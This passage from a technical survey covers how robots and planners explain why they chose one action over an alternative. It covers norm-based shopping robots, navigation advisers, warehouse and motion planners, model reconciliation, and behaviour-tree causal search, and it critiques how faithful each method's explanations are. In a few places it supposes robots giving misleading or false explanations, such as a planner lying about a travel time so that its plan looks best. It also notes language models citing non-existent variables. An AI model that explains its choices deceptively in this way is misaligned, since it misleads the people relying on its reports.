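The software still had to select one item. Arnold and colleagues say that the robot chooses arbitrarily among equally good plans, which could mean that the program drew a random number or that the glasses came first in a list. If the glasses came first, saying so would also be faithful, and more useful, because the owner would know to expect glasses again next time. An owner who cares which item the robot buys can give it a rule about that.

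### Supposing a different rule

Kasenberg, Roque and colleagues (2019) let users change the rules by talking to the robot in *Engaging in Dialogue about an Agent's Norms and Behaviors*. The conversations run on DIARC, a robot architecture made up of connected components. The software parses the user's sentence and translates it into temporal logic. Another component holds the simulated shop, runs the why-procedure and keeps the result in memory, so follow-up questions don't require repeating the whole computation. A language generator then turns the logic back into English.

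If the user says "You must not leave the store", the robot adds the rule. If the user then asks which rules it broke, its answer includes leaving the store, although the rule did not exist when it left. The robot removes the rule if the user says "You may leave the store". The user can also say "Suppose you didn't have to leave the store while holding everything." The robot then plans the trip without that requirement and reports that it would have left the store and broken no rules. If the user says "Make it so", the robot actually drops the requirement.

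The "suppose" command lets the owner find out what would have had to be different for the robot to act otherwise, though only for changes to the rules. For example, an owner can test whether the errand made the robot buy something. A why-answer doesn't provide this information because it compares two courses of action under the same rules.

However, the published reply, "I would have left the store", makes the result look more definite than it is. Without the errand, leaving at once is only one of several equally good plans. The robot could also buy the watch and then leave, and neither plan would break a rule. The 2020 paper mentions that giving every step a small penalty at the lowest priority could fix this, because leaving at once would then be the only best plan.

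Changing rules after the robot has acted also complicates accountability. If the user adds "You must not leave the store" and then asks why the robot left, the accurate answer is that it had no such rule at the time. To give that answer, the software would need a record of when the user added each rule. The why-procedure assumes that the robot did the best it could under its rules, so it has no branch for an alternative that turns out to be better.

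Adding rules carries some risk, because Kasenberg and colleagues give each new rule priority over the older ones. An owner who repeated "You must leave the store while holding everything" for emphasis might rank the errand above the ban on theft. The robot would then have reason to steal and could truthfully explain why it did. In the published conversations, the robot lists its rules without their ranks, so the owner might not notice the change before the theft. Kasenberg and colleagues suggest that only trusted users should be able to remove rules and that some moral rules should perhaps be permanent.

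### What readers made of the answers

Kasenberg and colleagues tested the wording with people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The 89 participants with usable data each read five conversations in one of three versions. The first version used the system's own replies. The second gave the same content but put the logical formulas into words almost literally, such as "always not leave the store and holding thing and not bought thing". The third used vague replies written by the researchers, such as "The alternative would have broken more important rules", which didn't specify the rules or the alternative.

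Participants rated three statements on a five-point scale: that they understood what the robot was trying to communicate, that they understood how it makes decisions, and that they trusted its ability to obey norms in a principled way. The system's replies scored higher than both other versions on the first two. On trust, they scored higher than the raw formulas (p = 0.004), but their lead over the vague replies fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06).

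The ratings show that people liked specific answers in readable English, but not that anyone understood the robot better, because nobody had to predict what it would do next. The comparison also included no false answers, so a fluent invention about the price of the glasses might have scored as well as the truth. In their 2020 paper, Kasenberg and colleagues warn against citing the results in support of the explanation algorithm, because all the versions used it and differed mainly in their language.

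### A simple and fully known shop

ShopWorld is deterministic, so each action has only one possible result. The robot can see the whole state of the shop, and its model of how the shop works is correct. Real robots lack these advantages. If the watch might slip from the gripper, a plan has many possible outcomes, and the robot can no longer compare one trip with one alternative. It would also have to explain cases where it chose well but was unlucky.

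A mistaken model causes a different problem. Suppose the shop has lowered its prices without the robot knowing, and the robot could now afford both items. "It was impossible for me to buy everything" would accurately reflect the robot's calculation, but it would be false at the shop's actual prices. As with the broken battery gauge, the answer could help someone find the fault, but only if it mentioned the prices the robot used.

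The robot's conversation is also limited. Its parser accepts only statements that apply a single "always" or "eventually" to a list of simple facts, and Arnold and colleagues concede that people unfamiliar with the expected phrasing would have trouble. The robot keeps no model of what the user already knows. It also speaks only when asked something, so it couldn't have warned a person like Guebara that she was pressing the wrong button.

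Computing time is also a problem, because it grows exponentially with the number of rules. Each machine with two states can double the number of combined states. ShopWorld's four machines multiply the number of shop states by at most 16. A shop with ten items would need 20 machines, which could multiply that number by about a million. On their conference poster for *Generating Explanations for Temporal Logic Planner Decisions*, Kasenberg, Thielstrom and Scheutz call the planner "impractical for nontrivial domains".

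### Saying why something was impossible

When the foil is impossible, the ShopWorld robot says only that. It would reply "It was impossible for me to buy everything" whether it was short of money or the till was broken. The owner would want to know which, because sending more money next time would help only if the robot had run short. Kasenberg and colleagues acknowledge that their program does not determine what made the foil impossible.

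*Axiom Learning and Belief Tracing for Transparent Decision Making in Robotics* (Mota and Sridharan, 2020) shows one way to supply the reason. In the study, a two-armed Baxter robot moved blocks, toys and household objects around on a table. The robot's knowledge is a logic program that includes the preconditions of its actions. For example, the robot cannot pick up an object that is underneath another.

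If somebody asks why the robot did not do X at a certain step, the program looks up every condition that would rule out X and answers with the ones that the robot believed held at that step. In a simulated scene, the user asks why the robot did not put the white block on the mug, and the robot replies, "Because the mug has irregular surface." When the user asks why it did not pick up the white block at the start, the program traces the belief that ruled out the action back to an observation, and the robot replies that it saw the green can on top of the block.

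The listener can learn from these answers what to change. If someone removes the can, the robot will be able to pick up the block. But the robot calls an action impossible whenever its knowledge rules the action out, even if the action is physically possible. A person could balance a small block on a mug, for example. Mota and Sridharan expect the robot to revise some of its knowledge, for instance if it finds that certain objects do stay put on an uneven surface.

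The researchers tested the robot on 20 arrangements of real objects, with five goals each, and asked four kinds of question about every plan. For "why not X?", the answers included every fact on a list of expected facts, and 96% of the facts they gave were on the list. When the researchers withheld some of the rules that the robot had learned from experience, the answers included only 69% of the expected facts. Without the learned rules, 55% of the plans for the real scenes were also incorrect, compared with none when the robot had them. This is what one would expect if the explanations draw on the same knowledge as the decisions. The scores don't measure whether a listener found the answers helpful. They also depend on the robot's vision, since it misjudged the spatial relations between objects about 15% of the time.

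In ShopWorld, the same method could report that, after buying the glasses, the robot did not buy the watch because it could no longer afford it. That is the missing reason why it did not buy both. But at the start of the trip the robot could afford the watch, so no precondition blocked it, and the choice between the two items was still a tie. An owner who asked "why not the watch?" and heard "I couldn't afford it" would get the wrong idea of why the robot chose the glasses, even though the answer was true once it had bought them.

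A robot also cannot use preconditions to explain why it rejected something it was able to do. When a user asks the Baxter why it did not pick up a toy pig, it replies that the pig "is not related to the goal". A robot needs a comparison like the one in ShopWorld to explain why it rejected an alternative that was possible and relevant but worse.

### Penalties instead of ranks

In *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents*, Merhout and Inclezan (2026) make that comparison with graded penalties. A policy-aware agent is a program whose decisions take account of written policies about what it may or must do. The program can break a policy, but doing so adds a penalty, and it looks for the plan with the lowest total. Their main example is scheduling hospital nurses, which involves no robot, but they also give sample policies for a self-driving car.

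The user picks a question from a template, such as why Zelda has 3 February off. The program forbids that assignment and solves the scheduling problem again. Any policy that the new schedule breaks becomes a reason for the original decision. Here the new schedule breaks the policy that Zelda's first weekly day off should be a Saturday. Each policy comes with a plain English sentence, which the program inserts into the answer. Listing the new schedule's violations is enough in this case because the original schedule had none. If it had some, the answer would need to leave out the violations that both schedules shared.

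Graded penalties allow compromises that ShopWorld's priorities rule out. The penalty for understaffing a shift is 5 points plus the number of missing nurses, so a shift that is one nurse short adds 6 points. Ignoring a nurse's preference adds 3. Ignoring three preferences adds 9, so the program would leave a shift one nurse short if that were the only way to satisfy all three. A hospital that did not want this could prevent it by ranking minimum staffing above preferences. The printed explanations list the policies but not the points, so a manager reading them could not see how the program had weighed staffing against preferences.

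In the other example, the user asks why Howard, who has no preferences of his own, is not on the day shift on 8 February. Putting him there means that Yanni, who prefers days, has to work that night. The solver gets stuck searching through the possible schedules, so the program stops it after five seconds and uses the latest schedule it has found. The program still answers that "all possible schedules would violate policies", and adds that other schedules might break different policies. An interrupted search cannot support that claim, because the solver may have missed a schedule that breaks no policy.

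Merhout and Inclezan showed both explanations to 12 people. Nine said the one about Howard made sense at first reading, although five wanted more information, and one suggested replacing the note with all the reasons for the decision. They could not have known from the text that the solver had run out of time. An accurate answer would have been that the program found no violation-free schedule in the five seconds it had.

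## A navigating robot asked why it did not go the other way

When a robot turns left at a junction and the person walking beside it expected it to turn right, the foil is easy to identify because the person can point at it. The true answer depends on how the robot chose. It may have scored its next few steps, planned the whole trip in advance, or searched for a path until its time ran out, and an answer that is faithful to one of these methods could be false for another.

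### Advisers that score the next move

SemaFORR is a program that steers a robot through a building without a map. *WHY* (Korpan, Epstein and colleagues, 2017) describes how a companion program explains SemaFORR's choices. SemaFORR picks one action at a time, from either a set of forward moves or a set of turns. It first applies a few fixed rules. One sends the robot towards a target it can see, and others veto actions, such as moving too close to an obstacle. If a person asks why the robot did not take a vetoed action, the robot gives the reason for the rule that vetoed it.

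When the rules leave several actions open, small procedures called advisers score each action from 0 to 10. Each adviser has a single preference, and the action with the highest total wins, with ties broken at random. The published example has four advisers and four moves:

| What the adviser favours | Move 1 | Move 2 | Move 3 | Move 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Getting close to the target | 0 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
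| Keeping away from obstacles | 0 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| Using spots that earlier trips often crossed | 2 | 0 | 10 | 2 |
| Going somewhere new | 3 | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 5 | 19 | 21 | 22 |

The robot makes move 4. To decide which advisers to mention, the program calculates each adviser's *t-support* for a move:

t = (c − m) / s

Here c is the adviser's score for that move, m is the mean of its scores for all the moves, and s is their standard deviation. The target adviser's scores have a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 4.69. Its t-support is therefore (10 − 3) / 4.69 = 1.49 for move 4 and (1 − 3) / 4.69 = −0.43 for move 2.

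If the person asks "Why didn't you take move 2?", the program subtracts each adviser's t-support for move 2 from its t-support for move 4. It mentions only advisers whose difference is greater than 1 in either direction. The target adviser favours move 4 by 1.92, and the adviser for new places favours move 2 by 2.22. The other two favour move 4 by 0.44 and 0.45, so the program leaves them out. The robot replies that it thought about move 2 because it would lead somewhere new, but "felt slightly more strongly" about move 4 because it gets them closer to the target.

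This answer names a real cause, because without the target adviser, move 4 would have scored only 12 and lost to move 3. But the two advisers in the answer together score move 2 above move 4, by 11 points to 10. Move 4 led only because the two advisers that the program left out of the answer added 2 points each. If those two were switched off, the robot would choose move 2, which a listener who relied on the answer would not expect.

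Another problem is that the formula measures each adviser's preference against the spread of that adviser's own scores. An adviser that scores four moves 5, 5, 5 and 6 has a t-support of 1.5 for the last one, and so does an adviser that scores them 0, 0, 0 and 10. The explanation would present the two preferences as equally strong, although the first adviser gave the last move a lead of only one point and the second gave it a lead of ten. Comparing the advisers by the points they added would match the decision more closely.

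Korpan and colleagues also suggest running SemaFORR alongside a different robot controller and using SemaFORR's advisers to explain what that controller does. If the other controller chose move 2, SemaFORR would look for advisers that supported move 2. The resulting explanation might be plausible, but those advisers would have had no part in the decision.

In simulation, a robot visited 230 destinations on a 60-by-90-metre office floor and made 107,902 decisions. The program took about 2.5 milliseconds to produce each explanation, and the language scored at roughly an American sixth-grade level on a readability formula. Korpan and colleagues left tests with people for future work. They set the cut-offs for phrases such as "slightly more" themselves, by inspecting decisions.

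The explanations also covered only the next action. Someone who asks "Why didn't you take the other corridor?" is asking about a whole route, and the robot in this study had never compared one route with another.

### Planning again with the asker's route

Robots that plan a whole job in advance can make that comparison. In *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021) turn the user's alternative into a constraint and have the planner solve the problem again. The program checks the new plan against the original problem and displays the two plans side by side, with their costs. The user can then add another constraint and repeat the process.

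Their example is a warehouse with six shelves in a ring. A robot called Jerry has to carry a pallet from shelf 3 to shelf 6. On the travel times they give, which are in minutes, the two routes compare as follows:

- past shelves 4 and 5: 5 + 1 + 3 = 9 minutes
- past shelves 2 and 1: 8 + 4 + 4 = 16 minutes

A robot, Jerry, goes past shelves 4 and 5. If somebody asks why it did not go past shelf 2, the program can forbid the move from shelf 3 to shelf 4, which leaves only the long way round. The answer is that the route past shelf 2 takes 7 minutes longer. The whole job might be delayed by more or less than that, because a second robot, Tom, is working at the same time and the two can block each other.

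Blocking explains one odd-looking action in the published plan. After preparing the shelves, Tom drives from shelf 1 to shelf 2 and does nothing there. When the user asks why, the program forbids the move and plans again, and the new plan takes 23.5 minutes instead of 20. If Tom stayed at shelf 1, Jerry could not deliver the second pallet there, so Tom would have to go back and fetch it. The program shows only the plans and their costs, so the user has to work out the blocking. In a study with 20 volunteers, those who saw the costs and highlighted differences were more satisfied than those who saw only the plans. One of them still wanted the system to show "the logic behind the reason".

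A total cost is even less informative when it combines several concerns. *Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning* (2020) describes a robot that weighs travel time against intruding on private areas and the chance of a collision. The robot takes a roundabout route and explains why by showing a more direct one and saying that its own route takes longer but is less intrusive and less likely to lead to a collision. This shows a person who wants the robot to hurry what they would be giving up.

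### When the comparison misleads

Comparing costs answers the question properly only if the planner finds the best plan both times. Any plan that satisfies the extra constraint also solves the original problem, so adding a constraint can never lower the cost of the best possible plan. Yet when Krarup and colleagues tested a planner on randomly generated questions, many of the new plans for the harder problems were better than the originals. In one crate-stacking problem, adding the constraint from a question reduced the plan's cost from about 256 to about 171. An accurate answer to "why not do it my way?" would have been that the planner had missed a better plan.

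The opposite mistake is harder to spot. Suppose the robot's route takes 16 minutes and the user's takes 14 at its best, but the planner stops early and returns a version of the user's route that takes 18. The display then shows the user's route as 2 minutes slower than the robot's, when it could have been 2 minutes faster. In the same tests, the planner found no plan at all for 86 of the 840 constrained problems within the time limit, which was three minutes for most of them, though this does not prove that no plan existed.

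The constraint can also fail to capture what the user meant. In the warehouse, a user asks why Tom did not prepare shelf 4. The program requires Tom to prepare it, so the new plan adds a detour to prepare the shelf and is otherwise unchanged. The job takes 3 minutes longer and nobody uses the shelf. The user probably wanted to know whether preparing shelf 4 could help, and this plan doesn't show that. Krarup and colleagues tried requiring the action to contribute to a goal. In the resulting plan, Tom put a pallet down on shelf 4 and picked it up again, which served no purpose either and made the job 9 minutes longer than in the original plan.

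Another user asks why Jerry delivered the first pallet before the second. In the new plan, Jerry delivers the second pallet and Tom delivers the first, so the user still can't see what would happen if Jerry delivered both in the other order. The user can fix this by adding a second constraint, but only if they notice that the program has answered a different question.

### Worse, blocked or never found

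A motion planner works out the exact movement, or trajectory, of a robot's base or arm. In *Towards providing explanations for robot motion planning*, Brandão, Canal and colleagues distinguish several answers to "why trajectory A rather than B?" B may hit an obstacle or break some other constraint. The robot's arm may be too short for it. B may be possible but worse than A by the planner's measure. Or the planner may never have found B, because the search space is so large that it often returns the best trajectory it happens to find.

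In one simulation, a robot had 10 seconds to plan a path to a shelf. It went round one side of a table, and the user asked why it had not gone round the left. The program reran the planner with more time until it found a path close to the one the user had drawn, which took about 30 seconds. The robot then answered that it had chosen its original path because its time budget was low, and that it would have found the other path with 30 seconds.

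"B is worse" and "the search never found B" lead a listener to expect different things. If B is worse, more planning time will not change the robot's choice, but a change in the costs might. If the search never found B, more time may be enough, and B may even be the better path by the robot's own measure. A robot that replied "the left side is longer" when it had missed a shorter path there would give a false reason, and nobody would think to give it more time. The 30-second figure is approximate because this kind of planner samples possible paths at random, so another run could take more or less time.

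A cost comparison can also be true without being the reason for the robot's choice. In another experiment, the robot had to grasp a handle, and the question was why it had not approached from the front. The suggested trajectory hit an object behind the robot, so the program found the nearest feasible one and asked whether that was what the user meant. It then reported that the robot's own trajectory had a lower cost. But the planner starts from one initial trajectory and improves it step by step. It may never have evaluated the frontal approach, and it could have returned the same trajectory even if the frontal approach had a lower cost.

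If the alternative turns out to be at least as good, the program's explanation is that the planner would have needed to start closer to it. To be faithful, the program would also have to check the effect of the starting point when the alternative is worse, by rating the frontal approach more favourably and seeing whether the planner switched.

Twenty-nine roboticists rated four explanations of this kind, two of which were about failures to find any trajectory. Each had a median rating of 6 out of 7. Three roboticists said that an answer about planning time should also explain why B is harder to find, for example because it goes through a narrow gap. Three others commented on a failure that the program attributed to a bad starting point, and said the planner should have tried several starting points anyway. These comments are a good reason to tell developers about search limits, though a passer-by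 might not know how to use this information.

### The smallest change that would make the other route best

Another kind of answer describes what would have to change for the robot to take the asker's route. In *Explaining Path Plan Optimality*, Brandão, Coles and Magazzeni find such changes for robots and video-game characters that plan on a navigation mesh, a map that divides the walkable ground into connected polygons. A planner ordinarily finds the best path for a given set of costs, but they use inverse optimisation, which starts with the desired path and looks for costs that would make it the best.

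In the warehouse, Jerry's route takes 9 minutes and the alternative takes 16, so travel times must change by more than 7 minutes to make the alternative faster. Jerry would go past shelf 2 if the stretch from shelf 3 to shelf 4 took more than 12 minutes instead of 5, if the stretch from shelf 3 to shelf 2 took less than 1 minute instead of 8, or if something blocked the way past shelf 5. All three explanations are true for a planner that finds the fastest route, but they give the asker different information. Someone who wants Jerry to use the other aisle can block shelf 5, but probably can't make a robot cover an 8-minute stretch in under a minute. The designers determine which explanation the asker hears by deciding which changes the program may consider.

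Later methods apply this approach to other maps. Alsheeb and Brandão (2023) explain why the fastest road route avoids a place the user names, using the fewest possible changes to road closures, one-way streets, speed limits and congestion. *Why did my robot choose this path* does something similar for off-road robots, where the reasons for a path include slopes and obstacles in the terrain. *Explanation Generation for Multi-Modal Multi-Agent Path Finding with Optimal Resource Utilization* (2020) covers several robots sharing a grid. Its method can report that there is no solution because one robot would collide with a particular obstacle, and suggest removing that obstacle.

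*Sufficient Reasons and Explanations for Reactive Systems* (2026) explains an event by looking for changes in a system's inputs over time. The method applies to any system that keeps responding to inputs, and would suit a robot that has no stored route to compare. An explanation is another possible run of the system in which some inputs differ and the event does not happen. It is minimal if no other run without the event differs from the real one in only some of those inputs at those time steps.

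Suppose a robot turned back at a door because its sensor read "closed" at steps 3 and 4, and a reading of "open" at either step would have let it through. Each reading then gives one minimal explanation. Changing both readings is not minimal, because changing one is enough. Changing an earlier instruction and the position of a passer-by could still be minimal, because neither change is a door reading. The definition rules out unnecessary changes, but someone still has to choose among the remaining explanations.

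### Correcting what the asker believes

People often expect the other route because they are wrong about the building or the robot. Chakraborti, Sreedharan, Zhang and Kambhampati proposed *model reconciliation* for such cases. Marfil and colleagues describe its aim as bringing the person's model closer to the robot's with as few changes as possible. An explanation based only on the robot's own model is a "soliloquy", useful only to someone who already knows that model well. The program instead looks for the fewest corrections that make the robot's plan the best one in the person's model too.

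A warehouse worker might remember crates in the aisle between shelves 3 and 4 and think it takes 15 minutes to get through. The worker might also believe that the stretch from shelf 3 to shelf 2 takes 6 minutes, when it takes 8. On these beliefs, Jerry's route takes 19 minutes and the route past shelf 2 takes 14. Correcting the 6 minutes to 8 would still leave the route past shelf 2 looking faster, at 16 minutes. Telling the worker that the crates have gone and the aisle takes 5 minutes brings Jerry's route down to 9, so this single correction is the explanation.

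Inverse optimisation would answer the same question with a hypothetical change to Jerry's map. Reconciliation instead changes the worker's beliefs to match the map, which is more useful when the worker is mistaken. If the worker already knows every travel time but hasn't added them up, reconciliation has no false belief to correct.

The short answer does leave the worker with a false belief about the way past shelf 2. Suppose new crates slow the first aisle to 11 minutes and the worker hears about it. Jerry will keep to its usual route, which now takes 15 minutes, because the other takes 16. The worker still thinks the other takes 14, so they will expect Jerry to switch. The explanation was true and addressed the question, but it was too short to let the worker predict Jerry's later choice correctly.

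To make these corrections, the robot has to know what the person believes. Brandão and colleagues doubt that this is practical in motion planning, where it may be hard to know which obstacle shapes or constraints a user is unaware of. In *EAGER*, Srivastava uses the user's question as evidence of those beliefs. In his example, a robot announces that it will change its gripper and then bring a package, and the user asks why it doesn't bring the package first, so the user must think that order is possible. The robot looks for the least information that would show it is not, which might be that its current gripper can't hold the package. This works only if the user's alternative is impossible and the robot has guessed correctly what the user doesn't know.

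The mistake may also be the robot's. If the crates are still there and Jerry's map is out of date, reconciliation would lead the worker to give up a correct belief. As with the broken battery gauge, the robot should report what it relied on by saying, "My map gives 5 minutes for that aisle." The process that Krarup and colleagues propose allows for such mistakes, since a user may examine the plans and conclude that the planner's model is wrong.

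An answer tailored to the listener can still be faithful. The robot may leave out what the listener already knows, or say "the other way is longer" to a child and "7 minutes longer" to an engineer. But if Jerry falsely told the worker that the stretch from shelf 3 to shelf 2 takes 30 minutes, the other route would seem to take 38 minutes, and Jerry's 19-minute route would look like the right choice. This lie is as short as the true explanation and just as effective at making the plan look best. Model reconciliation stays honest only if the program is restricted to corrections drawn from the robot's own model.

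A more recent proposal fits answers to listeners mainly by shortening them. *Ontological foundations for contrastive explanatory narration of robot plans* (2025) replaces an earlier algorithm, which narrated a plan in full, with one that compares two plans and narrates only the differences. But not every difference explains the choice. Only one of Jerry's routes goes past shelf 5, but the warehouse planner compares only times, so "because it goes past shelf 5" would be the wrong answer.

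## A memory-exercise robot run by a behaviour tree

A robot run by a behaviour tree works through checks and actions that its designers arranged in a fixed order, until one of them determines what it does next. It usually doesn't compare whole plans, as the shopping robot and the warehouse planner do.

### Ticks, sequences and fallbacks

Engineers draw a behaviour tree with its root at the top. The nodes at the ends of the branches are conditions, which check something, and actions, which do something. The nodes above them only control which of these run. The robot sends a signal, called a tick, down from the root at regular intervals. A node runs only when the tick reaches it, and then reports success, failure or "running", which means it has not finished.

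The two main kinds of control node pass the tick to their children from left to right:

- a *sequence* moves on to the next child only if the last one succeeded, so it succeeds only if all of them do;
- a *fallback* moves on only if the last one failed, so it succeeds as soon as one of them does.

Han, Giger and colleagues (2021), in *Building the Foundation of Robot Explanation Generation Using Behavior Trees*, describe a robot that collects parts for a gearbox. The branch for fetching a screw begins with a fallback that has two children. One is a sequence in which the robot goes to the screw station, detects a screw and picks it up. The other makes the robot ask a human for help, and runs only if the sequence fails. Extra nodes make the robot retry some steps up to three times.

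### Answers from the names in the tree

Han and colleagues build explanations from the names that programmers give the nodes. If someone asks "What are you doing?", the robot gives the name of the node that is running. For "Why are you doing this?", the program climbs the tree to the nearest node with a different name, which produces sentences such as "I lift torso in order to detect screw". The names of the enclosing branch and the root give the robot's subgoal and overall goal. When a fallback node has moved on to its next child, the program finds the child that failed, and the robot can say "I could not go pick screw because check if grasped failed."

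If the programmers chose accurate names, these answers correctly describe where the robot is in its tree. But suppose the robot picks up the screw on the first attempt and an onlooker asks, "Why did you not ask for help?" The true answer is that picking up the screw succeeded, so the tick never reached the request. The program for explaining failures produces no explanation, because nothing failed, and the program for "why" questions starts from the node that is running.

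Love, Andriella and Alenyà (2025), in *Temporal Counterfactual Explanations of Behaviour Tree Decisions*, point out that this method was not designed for questions about things that did not happen. It also leaves out counterfactuals, so someone who hears that the grasp check failed doesn't learn what would have made it succeed. Later methods can predict the robot's next action or mention the preconditions that allowed the current one. However, Love and colleagues found that only language models could already handle the full range of contrastive questions about a behaviour tree, and their answers were not guaranteed to match the tree.

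### Turning the tree into a causal model

Their main test case is a robot that leads a memory exercise. It shows the user a sequence of four to eight symbols, and the user tries to repeat it. Depending on the response, the robot can give a hint, show the sequence again or end it. Both the robot and the user are simulated.

While the tree runs, the software records every change in the variables that describe the exercise and the user, along with what each node returned and which action it chose. The software can use this record to reconstruct the situation at the moment a question is about.

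The software then builds a causal model from the tree. Each node gets one variable for whether it ran and another for what it returned, and each action node gets a third for the action it chose. The tree's structure determines how the variables are linked. A node's first child runs whenever the node does. In a sequence, each later child runs only if the one to its left succeeded, and in a fallback only if the one to its left failed. For the gearbox robot, whether it asked for help would therefore depend on the result of fetching the screw, which is what the onlooker needs to know.

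For each condition and action, the designers have to list the variables it reads, the variables it can change and the actions it can choose. They also have to provide a state model, which describes how facts about the world affect one another. In the memory exercise, for example, the user's attention and confusion affect their engagement.

Some nodes read a variable and then change it. For example, the node that shows the sequence reads the number of times the user has seen it and adds one. The model has separate copies of this count for before and after the change, so that the count doesn't become its own cause. The finished model of the memory exercise has 177 variables and 406 links, although the tree has only 33 nodes and the exercise and user have 26 variables.

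### Changing one thing at a time

A question to this system names a fact and a foil that are two values of the same variable, as in Miller's definition. The search for an answer has five steps:

1. The program restores the recorded values for the moment of the decision.
2. It sets aside every variable that could not have influenced the decision. The remaining variables are the decision's *ancestors*, those from which a chain of links leads to it.
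3. It intervenes on one ancestor, forcing it to a value it did not have. It does this for every alternative value of every ancestor, trying a limited set of values where a quantity varies continuously.
4. It keeps each change that produces the foil.
5. If no single change does, it tries changing two variables together, then three, up to a set limit. It stops at the smallest number that works and returns every answer of that size.

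Love and colleagues introduce the method with an example in which the user repeats the sequence wrongly and the robot ends the task. A caregiver asks why it did not show the sequence again. The robot has recorded the user's frustration as 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the program changes this to 0.7, the robot shows the sequence again. The answer is therefore that the robot ended the task because the user's frustration was 0.8, and would have shown the sequence again at 0.7 or below.

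In the simulation, the node that makes this choice reads five other variables, including the number of mistakes and how often the user has already seen the sequence. A caregiver might think the robot gave up because of the mistakes. The search also tests this, and reports the mistakes only if a different number of them would have led the robot to repeat the sequence.

The search also leaves out causes that the fact and the foil share, as Lipton's difference condition requires. For example, the robot could not have ended the task if the tick had never reached the node that makes the choice, so the tick's arrival is a cause of the ending. But stopping the tick does not produce the foil, in which the robot repeats the sequence. The program therefore discards this change, without anyone having to list the shared causes in advance.

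Changing variables together matters when a decision has more than one cause that is sufficient on its own. Suppose the robot also had a rule to end the task after three showings, and this user was frustrated and had seen the sequence three times. Lowering only the frustration or only the number of showings would not make the robot repeat the sequence, so the program would try changing pairs of variables and report both. But because the program stops early, if some odd single change also made the robot repeat the sequence, the caregiver would hear only about that change.

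The answer about frustration is more limited than its wording suggests. If the program tries only tenths, the real threshold could be 0.75. The counterfactual also assumes that everything else stays as recorded, so it does not guarantee that the robot will behave the same way the next time the user's frustration is 0.6. The search changes the values the node reads but not the node's rule. ShopWorld's owner could suppose a different rule and see what the robot would have done, but a caregiver who asks "why 0.7?" needs an answer from whoever chose that number.

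Frustration is also awkward to use in an explanation. The simulation sets its value, but a real robot would have to estimate it, perhaps from the user's face or voice. As with the broken battery gauge, the faithful answer would then report the robot's estimate: "I estimated his frustration at 0.8."

### Planting a cause and finding it again

Love and colleagues tested the search on known causes. They ran a tree from a default starting state, changed one variable in that state and ran the tree again. At the first point where the two runs differed, the program queried why the second run had behaved as it did rather than as the first run had. The search passed if its answers included the changed variable. They call the pass rate *target recovery*.

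The first test used 450 randomly generated combinations of trees and states, with up to 8 conditions and actions and up to 12 yes-or-no variables. Of 1,800 comparisons, 1,113 showed no change in behaviour, so there was nothing to ask about. The search recovered the changed variable in all 687 others.

The memory-exercise experiment compared a typical user with four altered ones: one who was extremely frustrated, one with no attention, one without quick reactions and one with no memory. Each comparison used 50 runs. The robot's behaviour changed in 196 of the 200 runs, and the search identified the altered trait in all 196. The search took 0.52 seconds on average and 1.3 seconds at most.

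The test makes a perfect score fairly easy to achieve, because the second run differs from the first in only one starting value. Restoring that value recreates the first run, including the foil, so the changed variable must be among the answers as long as the model is accurate and the search tries that value. For the random trees, the test therefore mainly checks that the code does what its designers intended. The memory exercise may be somewhat harder, because the runs can diverge several ticks after the start, and the search changes the variable only within the tick it is explaining.

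For the same reason, the test provides little evidence about decisions with several causes. When one change is enough, the search stops before it tries pairs, so the half-second average probably covers only single changes. The 177 variables in the memory exercise form 15,576 pairs, and most variables have several values to try. A real question that required changing two or three variables together could take far longer to answer, unless the decision had few ancestors.

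The search still has an important strength that doesn't depend on the score. It runs the robot's own decision functions, rather than an approximation of them, with the altered values to find out what the robot would have done. An outsider with the record and the software could rerun the node with frustration at 0.7 and see whether the result is to repeat the sequence.

### Facts about the robot and assumptions about the user

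The search can go wrong if the designers gave it wrong information. If they forgot to list frustration among the variables the deciding node reads, the search would never try changing it. It might report that the robot would have repeated the sequence after fewer mistakes, which could be true but would leave out the cause the caregiver most needed to know. It might also find nothing, which would not prove that the foil was impossible.

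Love and colleagues acknowledge this problem and show how a single missing link can hide a whole group of explanations. For example, if the model omits that an action changes a variable, no explanation of that variable can mention the action. Their tests could not measure how often such mistakes would matter in practice, because they wrote the state model to match the rules of the simulation.

The state model raises another difficulty when people ask follow-up questions. The caregiver might hear that the robot ended the task because the user's engagement was low, and ask why it was low. The program can answer by applying the same search to engagement, and can follow causes back into earlier ticks. Its answer might be that engagement was low because attention was low.

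The two answers look alike but have different support. Anyone with the robot's code can check how engagement affects the decision, but the effect of attention on engagement is the designers' theory about people. If the man could not hear the robot properly, a robot relying on this theory might wrongly tell his caregiver that he wasn't paying attention. The robot should therefore word the two kinds of claim differently.

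The search also assumes that the same inputs always lead to the same result. The simulated user makes random slips, but the program fixes the random numbers in advance, so each replay contains the same slips. A real user can't be replayed, so a claim like "With a shorter sequence, he would have got it right" could at best be stated as a probability. Love and colleagues say this assumption is probably the biggest limitation of their method, and propose using probabilities in later versions.

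### Two language models with the same information

A language model can accept a contrastive question in ordinary words and needs no causal model. To test this approach, Love and colleagues gave two models a written description of the task, the tree and the state model, along with the raw record and some examples of correct explanations. One prompt asked for a single reason, and the other asked for several reasons with counterfactuals. The results come from the same 200 runs of the memory exercise, and the four runs without a change in behaviour again produced no question.

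| Model and prompt | Usable explanations | Target recovery | Share of reasons that the search also found | Runs naming a variable that does not exist | Mean time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| phi4, one reason | 190 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 188 | 2.3 |
| phi4, several reasons | 195 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 161 | 4.3 |
| deepseek-r1, one reason | 195 | 0.45 | 0.59 | 8 | 14.3 |
| deepseek-r1, several reasons | 179 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 31 | 23.8 |

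The recovery rates are low partly because of the scoring. The search returned nearly 10 answers per question on average and passed if the changed variable was anywhere among them. A model that gave one valid reason failed if that reason was not the changed variable. The fourth column is fairer because it counts any valid reason. By that measure, the better model was still wrong about two times in five. Some of the non-existent variables resembled real ones, such as "UserEngagementLevel" for "UserEngagement", but others, such as "SequenceEffectiveness", had no counterpart in the exercise. Even when the models named a valid variable, they often gave it the wrong value.

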